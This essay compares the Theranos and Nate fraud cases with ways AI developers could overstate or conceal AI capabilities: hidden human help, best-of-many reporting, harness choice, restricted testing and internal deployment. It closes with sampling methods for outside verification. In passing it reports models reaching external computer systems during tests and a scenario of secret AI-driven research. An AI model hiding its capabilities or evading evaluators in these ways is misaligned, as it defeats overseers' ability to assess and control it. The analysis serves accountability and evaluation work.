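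In February 2020 an employee of an investment fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. According to the SEC's complaint, he answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time for a broad mix of users, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The complaint alleges that people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were actually completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month a second funding round closed, a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

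The fund's employee had tried the app before investing, and the purchase appeared to go through. This was like a visitor to Theranos getting a correct blood result from a hidden Siemens machine. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases worked, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

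Prosecutors allege that Saniger used trade secrecy as a cover. In its summary of the indictment, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says he told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. He allegedly gave false reasons for this, including that the data was a "trade secret". A competitor could at least have learned something from the design of Holmes's altered analyzer, whereas Nate's automation rate would have revealed how well the app worked but not how to build one.

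Like Theranos, Nate did some real engineering. Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it was never able to complete purchases consistently. In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday shopping season, he told engineers to build simple bots to handle some orders, although he had repeatedly said that Nate did not use bots. The news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and shut down in January 2023.

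These are still allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025). *The First Real Test* (June 2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes both cases as in their early stages, with motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. It calls the matter the first of its kind to head toward a trial instead of a settlement.

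### Could people secretly do an AI's research?

Hidden workers could not replace a chatbot that answers millions of people within seconds. Even Nate's much smaller business seems to have strained its call centre. Hidden workers could more plausibly produce the results behind a developer's claims about its own research, because those claims may rest on a handful of results that each took days, and nobody outside knows how long they should have taken.

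Suppose a developer announces that an AI agent spent three days designing a better way to train models. The company's researchers might have chosen a question they already partly knew how to answer, stopped the agent whenever it went wrong and rewritten its conclusions. To make the agent look more capable than it is, the developer would only need to leave the researchers' part out of the announcement.

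The developer would have to keep outsiders away from the session logs, which normally record each instruction a person typed and each change the agent made. An evaluator who could read a random sample of complete logs would probably notice the researchers' help. The timing might also look odd, for instance if an agent that supposedly worked alone made all its progress during office hours. The researchers who did the work would also know, and might resent losing the credit.

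Exaggerating how independently a model worked is much easier than inventing the work. Every AI research project involves some human help, and people haven't agreed how much help makes "the AI did it" false. OpenAI disclosed that people had intervened in over half of its agents' longer successful tasks. If it had published only the success rate, the figure would have been accurate, but many readers would have assumed the agents worked alone.

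American courts have begun to distinguish vague boasts about AI from factual claims. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* reported on a Delaware ruling that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. Saniger's figure of 93% to 97% was a factual claim of this kind, while a statement like "AI is transforming our research" would be much harder to prove false.

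### Discarded attempts and extra computing

A developer can also make an unreliable model look more capable by showing only its successes. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The developer could then publish one good solution without mentioning the failed attempts.

This is more misleading the harder it is to recognise the good solution. If the solution is a mathematical proof that a computer program can check, the 49 failures waste only computing time, and the proof is just as valid. But if each attempt is an idea for training a model that takes a week to test, trying 50 of them one after another would take almost a year. If an experienced researcher instead picks out the promising idea by judgement, the researcher has done an important part of the work.

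A developer can also make a model look better than it is by running a test several times and reporting only the best score. If a model's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of six runs will on average be almost 4 points above the model's true average. The developer can therefore report an improvement even if the model has not improved.

Extra computing can also raise a score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing or better supporting software, or tested a different set of problems. Most people remembered the 25%, although OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's.

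A developer that wanted to hide discarded attempts or extra computing would have to keep outsiders from seeing its experiment records and computing bills. This would be easier than hiding a roomful of Siemens analyzers, because outsiders already expect a developer to run a huge number of experiments. The developer could probably mislead people this way without telling any employee to lie.

### How much a harness can change a score

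A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what information the model receives, how much of its earlier work the model can review, and which tools it can use. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, got two very different scores on the same test when run with different harnesses.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, which is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

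| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

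The better score did not come from spending more on computing. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

From the start, ARC Prize published both sets of scores and costs and explained how each harness worked. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* define the two conditions. OpenAI had also disclosed the effect in July, when it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the two Astra scores in his notes on the launch.

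The most widely shared comparison was still 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% came from a different one. Astra scored about 8 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the same harness, but nearly 13 times as high in the mixed comparison. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by The Next Web, admits that the site's launch coverage made this mistake.

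The Standard harness score is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own features. The same model also plays the games in both cases, whereas the Edison had no part in a blood test that Theranos ran on a Siemens machine.

A harness for AI research could contain much more human knowledge than ARC Prize's does. It might include detailed instructions, written by people with several years of experience, on which experiments are worth trying and what to do when training fails. If the developer said only that "the model" had made a discovery, an outsider might expect it to do equally well in an unfamiliar field without such instructions.

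A developer would have to stop outsiders from running the model without its special harness to hide how much the harness helps. ARC Prize could compare Astra's results with and without the special harness because it had access to the model and controlled the test. In an internal research project, the developer usually controls both the test and access to the model.

### What developers have good reason to keep secret

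AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than Theranos did. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, could run the model without paying to train it. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards against misuse. Developers also protect their training methods, since a rival that learned which ones worked could skip months of failed experiments.

So a developer that refuses to show outsiders its research records does not look suspicious. It could cite the real threats from competitors and hackers, and would not have to invent an excuse as Saniger allegedly did.

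A developer's refusal to publish information should worry people more if the information would not help a competitor. Competitors would learn very little about how to train a model from the number of attempts behind a result, or the share of attempts in which a person stepped in. But if a developer published how much time each AI tool saved in each stage of training, competitors would know which tools to copy. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's evidence, and an outsider who has not seen the evidence cannot easily judge whether the reason was good.

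Secrecy towards employees would be harder to maintain. Most Theranos staff never used the Edison and could believe that another team had a better machine. At an AI developer, hundreds of researchers may use the company's best model every day. If the company says its agents can do several days of research alone, these researchers can compare the claim with their own recent experience. A developer could restrict its best model to a small group, but it would lose much of the model's benefit.

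Saniger allegedly handled this problem by forbidding his automation engineers to tell colleagues how the AI was progressing. Nate's other employees worked on an app and didn't need to use the AI. A similar order in a research laboratory would be much stranger, and people would ask why.

### What AI employees can tell outsiders

Employees who know a claim is exaggerated still have to be able to say so. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that these terms existed. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

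A non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize a company, can silence people who don't intend to reveal any secrets. A former employee who says "the agents are much less useful than the company claims" gives competitors no technical information, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement might not stop her. A non-disparagement agreement could, because her statement is criticism.

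Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI then told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required employees to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

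Theranos's lawyers threatened people individually. The OpenAI episode shows that a company can discourage criticism without doing that, by having employees sign a standard document in their last week. It doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding exaggerated research claims, and Kokotajlo's main worry was about safety.

Current law gives AI employees reasonable protection if they report that the company is deceiving investors:

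- An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money.
- At private companies, the main federal protection against retaliation in securities cases begins only once the employee has reported to the SEC. Employees of listed companies also have protection when they tell a supervisor. Anthropic's staff should therefore have gained some protection when its shares began trading in November 2026.
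- California protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about something they reasonably believe is illegal.
- SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, adds protection for employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, and a developer cannot use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

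The gaps in these protections mostly involve exaggeration that breaks no clear law. Suppose a developer tells a newspaper that its agents do half of its research, and an engineer thinks the true figure is nearer a tenth. If investors relied on the claim, the engineer can go to the SEC. If the claim only impressed the public, she may have nothing illegal to report. SB 53 would rarely help, because a model that is weaker than advertised is not usually a catastrophic danger. None of these protections gives her a general right to talk to a reporter.

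In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, including Kokotajlo, similarly wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report serious dangers even when no specific law covers those dangers, but it would probably not protect someone who reported an inflated productivity figure.

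Former employees' reports don't always persuade courts, either. In April 2026 a judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit accusing the data company Innodata of exaggerating its AI, though he left the investor free to file an improved complaint. *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026) reports that he found the former employees' testimony too vague, and that they had admitted Innodata had at least one working AI product. Judges have given weight to such testimony in other cases, according to *The Rise of AI Washing* by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors. It mentions GigaCloud, whose software allegedly relied on manual labour, and Sema4, which allegedly misrepresented a "state-of-the-art AI" data engine.

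The Innodata ruling matters for frontier developers because their AI plainly works. A former employee would have to show how far a claim was from the truth. She would need figures to do that, and those are the information her confidentiality agreement is most likely to cover.

### Boards, committees and official partners

AI developers' boards have included people much better able to judge the technology than Theranos's directors were. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair its Safety and Security Committee. Kolter could spot problems in the results of a training experiment, which Theranos director James Mattis could not have done with the results of an assay.

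But the committee's job was to oversee safety, and its main power was to delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It could do that job well without checking whether AI had doubled the pace of research. An investor who took the committee's existence as support for the company's productivity figures would be making much the same mistake as people who saw generals on the Theranos board and assumed the army used the machine.

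Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. This should make the directors less eager to please shareholders, but it doesn't show outsiders which research records anyone has read.

Directors may also have less power over a chief executive than they think. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found a breakdown in trust, but concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's statements to investors and customers. The episode is therefore not evidence of exaggerated claims, but it shows that support from staff and investors can protect a chief executive from the board, as Holmes's voting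 control protected her.

Official partnerships may lend a developer more credibility than boards do. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test models from leading developers. They have mostly looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer could truthfully announce in one paragraph that a government institute had tested its new model and in the next that the model led a large part of its research. Some readers would assume that the institute had also checked the claim about research.

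A developer that wanted this effect could give the directors or officials access to everything and rely on their not asking about research productivity. The simplest way to expose this would be to ask each of them what they had personally examined. Roughead and Shultz answered that sort of question under oath in 2017, and their answers gave much less reason to trust Theranos than their reputations had.

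A company can mislead even professional auditors if they rely on the information it gives them. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, allegedly fabricated results for software that was supposed to use AI to detect fraudulent ad views. He pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a sentence of a year and a day, according to Quinn Emanuel. The SEC had also accused him of lying to Kubient's auditors. The external auditors in the White House accord could be misled in the same way.

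### Choosing what the testers see

A developer can influence an outside test by choosing which version of a model to submit. Developers save many versions during training, and they can tune a model for a particular kind of task. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned the ranking with an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the one the public could download. The public version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

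Meta's announcement had mentioned that the entry was an experimental chat version, but LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Shivalika Singh, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Several companies could test privately, and there are good reasons to do so. But a company that tries 27 versions and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as skill.

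A short visit also limits what testers can find. Suppose an evaluator watches an agent complete all ten of the research tasks it is given. Even if the evaluator picked the tasks at random, the agent's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, because an agent with that rate would complete ten in a row about 5% of the time. If the developer picked the tasks, the evaluator learns almost nothing about how the agent would do on others.

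The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. Epoch AI created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch later said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch held some back to check whether it had. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But for a while, mathematicians who wrote problems for the test and people who read about it did not know that OpenAI, whose models were being tested, had funded it.

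Holmes refused to let Theranos's results be compared with those of Stanford's laboratory. An AI developer that refused all outside testing would now attract suspicion, so one that wanted to exaggerate its results would do better to allow several small tests, keep the right to approve publication, and approve only the most flattering ones. Outsiders could discover this only if they knew how many tests had taken place. An evaluator could protect itself by announcing each agreement before starting work and saying whether the developer can veto publication.

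Restricting outside scrutiny is probably the Theranos method that an AI developer could copy most easily. It requires no false statement and involves very few people, and each restriction has a respectable explanation. A developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that the model is not finished, that its staff are too busy for a longer visit, or that publishing a report might help hackers.

### Why exaggeration is hard to keep up

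Theranos never sold its machine, so outsiders could not inspect or test it. AI developers earn most of their money by selling access to their models, so outsiders can test them. Epoch tested o3 on FrontierMath within days of its release, and users noticed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 almost at once. A developer that claimed extraordinary research abilities for an internal model would face awkward questions if its next product could not do anything similar.

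Rivals would ask those questions too. Siemens could have judged the Edison better than almost anyone, but it had no way to get one. OpenAI and Anthropic can each rent the other's models as easily as any other customer can. Each company knows how hard AI research is and has a commercial reason to expose a competitor's inflated claim. But it may also have a reason to stay quiet, if investors' enthusiasm for one developer helps all of them raise money.

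People also move often between AI developers, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Someone who joins from a rival can't lawfully share its secrets, but she knows from experience roughly how much its agents helped her. If the rival then claims something ten times better, she will doubt it and probably tell her new colleagues. Theranos was also in California, but its scientists couldn't move to a competitor that ran hundreds of tests on a similar small device, because there wasn't one.

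These checks are much better at testing what a model can do than how the developer built it. A customer can give a new model a hard programming problem and see whether it succeeds. But if the developer says that AI did half the work of building the model, the customer can't test this, because skilled people working long hours could have built the same model.

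## Could the same methods hide a capability that exists?

Customers also cannot tell whether a developer has played down how much of the work AI did. Theranos had no reason to do this, because investors were paying for a powerful machine and Holmes had a weak one. An AI developer can have reasons to look weaker than it is. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating.

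A developer may understate a capability by mistake. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic admitted in an amended share-offering document that it had not always recognised sharply accelerated progress promptly. Anthropic also said that it might soon reach its own threshold for such progress, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it.

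### Reasons to look weaker

Leading developers publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. If a model crosses one, its developer may have to improve security against theft, limit who can use the model or hold back the next one. These precautions are expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its security. The company warned in its prospectus that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

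A developer could delay these burdens by reporting a lower capability, possibly without falsifying anything. METR found that reasonable analyses of Anthropic's test scores gave estimates of the acceleration both well below and well above a factor of two. If a policy set its threshold at a doubling, a developer that wanted to stay below it could choose one of the lower estimates and credibly defend it.

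*speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists further motives. A government that learned how capable a company's AI had become might take over the company or order it to slow down. Rivals might race harder if they thought the winner would take everything. A hostile state would have more reason to steal the model.

### Reasons to boast

However, an AI developer has a strong incentive to tell shareholders when a capability central to its business plan is working. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI. He said Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

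Competition for customers can also push a company to reveal its capabilities. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum. Recruiting can add to this pressure, because good researchers would rather join a company that seems to be winning.

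So far, developers seem to have boasted about capabilities more often than they have hidden them, since both companies have volunteered large figures for how much of their work AI does. But a developer can play up its strength to investors and play it down to regulators. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic listed a training delay among the business risks in its October prospectus. After the shares began trading, Amodei described a delay, which the post takes to be the same one, as a safety measure. Both descriptions could be accurate, but each on its own would give a different impression of the company's priorities.

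### The gap between internal and public models

Some gap between the models a developer has internally and the ones it sells is normal, because it has to finish and test a model before selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on governing internal AI, predicts that developers will use their most advanced future systems internally first.

In September 2026, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but did not say which. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. A computer has checked some of the proofs, but OpenAI warned that others might contain errors.

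However, OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

Withholding a model is different from misrepresenting it. Anyone who read the announcement knew that OpenAI had something better than it was selling. OpenAI would have misrepresented its capabilities if it had said that the public model was its best, or told a regulator that none of its systems could do original mathematics. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports a different objection from the mathematicians' group that OpenAI consulted, which asked developers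 to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use.

Anthropic also has a gap between its internal and public models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Tech Trenches also cites a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. If AI is now improving twice as fast as before, that four-month delay equals eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

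Developers can have good reasons for the delay. After an unreleased OpenAI model won a gold medal in the 2025 mathematical olympiad, a researcher there said that "public releases nowadays have high requirements for level of polish", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. By November 2026, the reason was often safety. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at the two companies, where many employees no longer believed that the newest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the company permanently. Safety is a much better reason for secrecy than Holmes had, but never releasing the models would leave outsiders knowing even less about what the best systems can do.

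### Running the four methods in reverse

Holmes needed the null protocol and the hidden Siemens machines because she had to show visitors something, whereas a developer that wants to hide a strength can simply show nothing. For example, until November 2026 OpenAI did not publish its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. It reports that, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the scores were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematics problems consistently.

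If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from *e*^−0.99, or 37%, to *e*^−0.76, or 47%. OpenAI could have kept this improvement secret without arousing suspicion. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, accepted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing would show competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

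Employees would still make a capability hard to hide, because the researchers who use a model every day know what it can do. But according to the forum essay, a company whose AI did most of the research could manage with a very small human team. It could also monitor the AI workers completely and erase their memories. The essay still describes a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds up until AI surpasses people in every important field, as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". That seems fair, although a company would need extremely capable AI before it could do without most of its human researchers.

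A developer could use substitution by showing officials a weaker system than the one it uses internally, even if both run on the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their own staff versions without the usual refusals, and may let those versions read private code or launch training runs. An official who tried only the public chatbot would learn little about what the same model could do with those permissions.

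Board members with authority, such as generals, matter less for hiding a capability, because the company isn't making a claim for them to support. A reputation for candour might help, though. If a developer often warns about its own technology, people may not suspect that it is leaving something out.

Restricted testing can hide a capability as well as it hid Theranos's failing technology, and perhaps better. When a model completes a task, the tester knows the model is capable of it, but a failure may only mean that the tester had the wrong version, too little time or poor tools. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of independent attempts. A tester allowed one attempt has a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while the developer's staff, if they can make 20 attempts, have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing at least one success.

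The choice of harness can affect scores just as much, as GPT-6 Astra's two sets of results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI advertised the higher scores, but a developer that wanted to hide the capability could have allowed only the harness that produced the lower ones.

A fair test can also become outdated. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. Or a developer might skip the tests altogether, as the forum essay suggests.

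### Who would be the victim?

The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, who had funded a machine that did not do what she said. If a developer has better AI than it admits, its investors own something more valuable than they thought, and its customers still get the product they paid for. Governments and the public lose time to prepare, but American fraud law mainly protects money and property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued gambling licence was not the state's property, so lying to obtain one was not mail fraud. Prosecutors could face a similar difficulty with a developer that lied only to avoid regulation.

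A company that understates what it has can still cheat shareholders, who may sell their shares for too little. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found very rich ore in Ontario and kept quiet while it acquired the surrounding land. Several insiders bought shares. The following April the company issued a press release playing down rumours of a find, then announced a major one four days later. A federal appeals court accepted that the company could delay disclosing the discovery for business reasons, but held that insiders could not trade on the secret. Some shareholders who had sold after the first press release later won damages.

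The same distinction would apply to AI. A developer could usually keep quiet about a breakthrough, but could not falsely deny it while people were selling their shares. People have sold Anthropic shares every trading day since the company listed in November 2026. A private developer has fewer sellers, who are often employees, and it may buy some of their shares itself.

People who buy shares can lose too, because a hidden capability may also be a hidden risk. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may soon have to pay for safeguards or delay a product. That is probably why securities law led Anthropic to disclose so much about its internal work. Hindustan Times counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, which also described four models that had reached external computer systems during tests. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes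 a warning that using AI in research might advance the models' abilities faster than the company could develop safety measures.

### Duties that would still apply

Some laws against false statements apply even if nobody loses money. It is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its authority. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could cover a developer that denied crossing a threshold.

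California and New York also require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. The regulators don't receive test data, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. New York will require developers to register, but registration identifies the companies and not their internal models.

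A developer may promise very little in its own framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Without such provisions, a company can hardly violate its framework by how it deploys models internally, though it would still have to send the summaries.

Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act covers many internal systems because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. The preamble's exception for purely internal processes makes that less certain. Even on their reading, a company owes regulators detailed reports on a model's abilities only when it places the model on the market. Until then, it mainly gives them a high-level description of its safety procedures.

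### What might give it away

Research output is the most informative sign when outsiders can check it. A computer-verified proof shows that somebody or something at the company could produce it, and 372 groups of results in one release are hard to attribute to a few hidden mathematicians. But a developer that wanted to hide the model would not publish them. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and guessed that the research had become secret. Outsiders would learn much less from a similar silence in AI, because developers already keep many of their methods private.

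Computing use is visible but hard to interpret. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether it is answering customers or running research agents. In principle, someone could estimate how much computing the public products need and look for an unexplained surplus, but the forum essay acknowledges that this would be very hard without the company's own figures. A remarkable capability may also need little computing to demonstrate. OpenAI said its average mathematical result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even if all 4,000 problems took that long, the total would be about 12,000 hours, which would presumably be too little to notice in the company's ordinary traffic.

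Hiring is a weaker sign. A company whose AI could do junior researchers' work might stop recruiting them, but a company without such an AI might also stop, to save money. The first company could easily hide the change by moving people to other teams or saying that it wanted a smaller, more talented staff.

Departures are stronger evidence when people give up money to leave and explain why. But researchers also leave to start companies, and those who say that AI has become frighteningly capable may sound like part of the hype. Readers discussing the forum essay thought a whistleblower would need model outputs, logs or internal correspondence to be convincing. One suggested that a company could arrange false leaks so that people would ignore a real one.

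Mills's report is better evidence than a single resignation because many sources described the gap. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which does not deny that such models exist. But the sources were unnamed, and outsiders cannot measure the size of the gap from their accounts.

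## How could outsiders check such claims without exposing trade secrets?

Holmes testified, as O'Brien reported, that Theranos told the FDA about the altered Siemens analyzers but kept them secret from Walgreens. Telling the FDA carried little risk of a leak, because federal law forbids its officials to reveal trade secrets they learn in their work, and an official who does so can go to prison. So even by Holmes's account, an outsider could know one of Theranos's most valuable secrets without Siemens finding out.

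Officials can't confirm that a machine works without testing it, even if they have heard about it. No federal official examined the Edison until almost two years after the launch. To check a claim, an outsider needs enough access to find out whether it is true and the freedom to tell others the answer.

### What the checker needs

Theranos passed several checks because it controlled what the checkers saw. The Mount Sinai researchers found problems partly because they chose the volunteers and the tests themselves. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI developer would need to pick research tasks at random rather than accept the company's best examples.

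The evaluator also has to follow the work from start to finish. A correct result at a Theranos demonstration could come from a hidden commercial machine, and one in AI research could come from a person's undisclosed help. For each task, the evaluator therefore needs the complete log of what people typed and corrected, along with the failed attempts and the developer's computing use.

Summaries are a poor substitute for these records. CMS inspectors found the worst vitamin D discrepancies in an unpublished study that Theranos had done itself. METR caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey only because it had seen more than the public summary.

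Records also have to survive unaltered, which the Theranos database did not. A developer could send the evaluator a hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Nobody can realistically reconstruct the logs from it, and changing even one character in them would produce a different hash. The evaluator could later ask for a particular day's logs and use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited them since. The hash would not show that the logs were accurate to begin with or stop anyone from deleting them.

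Checks also work better when the company can't prepare for them. A Theranos employee could set up the null protocol because he knew about the next day's meeting, whereas CMS arrived unannounced in 2015. In AI research, most of the evidence is in the logs, so the main requirement is that the developer not know in advance which tasks the evaluator will draw.

Logs show what happened on past projects. To find out what the AI can do without help, the evaluator could give some of the same tasks to the developer's model and have it work alone. The test would need to use the strongest internal model, not a weaker public version.

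The evaluator should also talk to staff in private. Cheung and Shultz knew things about the Edison that no visitor could have seen. Similarly, an AI researcher may know that a colleague rescued a project in an unlogged conversation.

Finally, the evaluator has to be able to publish a conclusion. Pfizer's low opinion of Theranos didn't help investors because they never heard it. A finding such as "people did substantial unreported work in 4 of the 20 tasks" would be very useful to an investor and would reveal nothing to a competitor about how to train a model.

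### How many tasks would be enough?

Suppose people secretly did much of the work in 20% of the tasks that a developer credits to AI, and that inspecting a task always reveals this. If outsiders inspect ten tasks chosen at random, the chance that they find no such case is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. With twenty tasks, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%.

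If the developer picks the tasks, the probability of finding a problem can be zero. Four out of five tasks are clean, so the developer can easily pick twenty clean ones.

Inspection will not always reveal hidden human work. If a fraction *h* of the tasks involve such work and inspecting one of them reveals it with probability *c*, then inspecting *n* random tasks will reveal at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *hc*)^*n*. The table gives this probability for several values of *hc*, the share of all tasks in which the evaluator would find hidden human work.

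| Share of tasks an inspection would expose | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |

A small sample will therefore usually catch a common deception but is likely to miss a rare one. That seems acceptable here, since a developer that hid human work in 2% of its tasks would be exaggerating only slightly, unless those were the few tasks it advertised. An evaluator could inspect the advertised tasks separately.

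A small sample can also show that a problem exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common the problem is. If the evaluator finds hidden work in 4 of 20 tasks, the true share of tasks with hidden work could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

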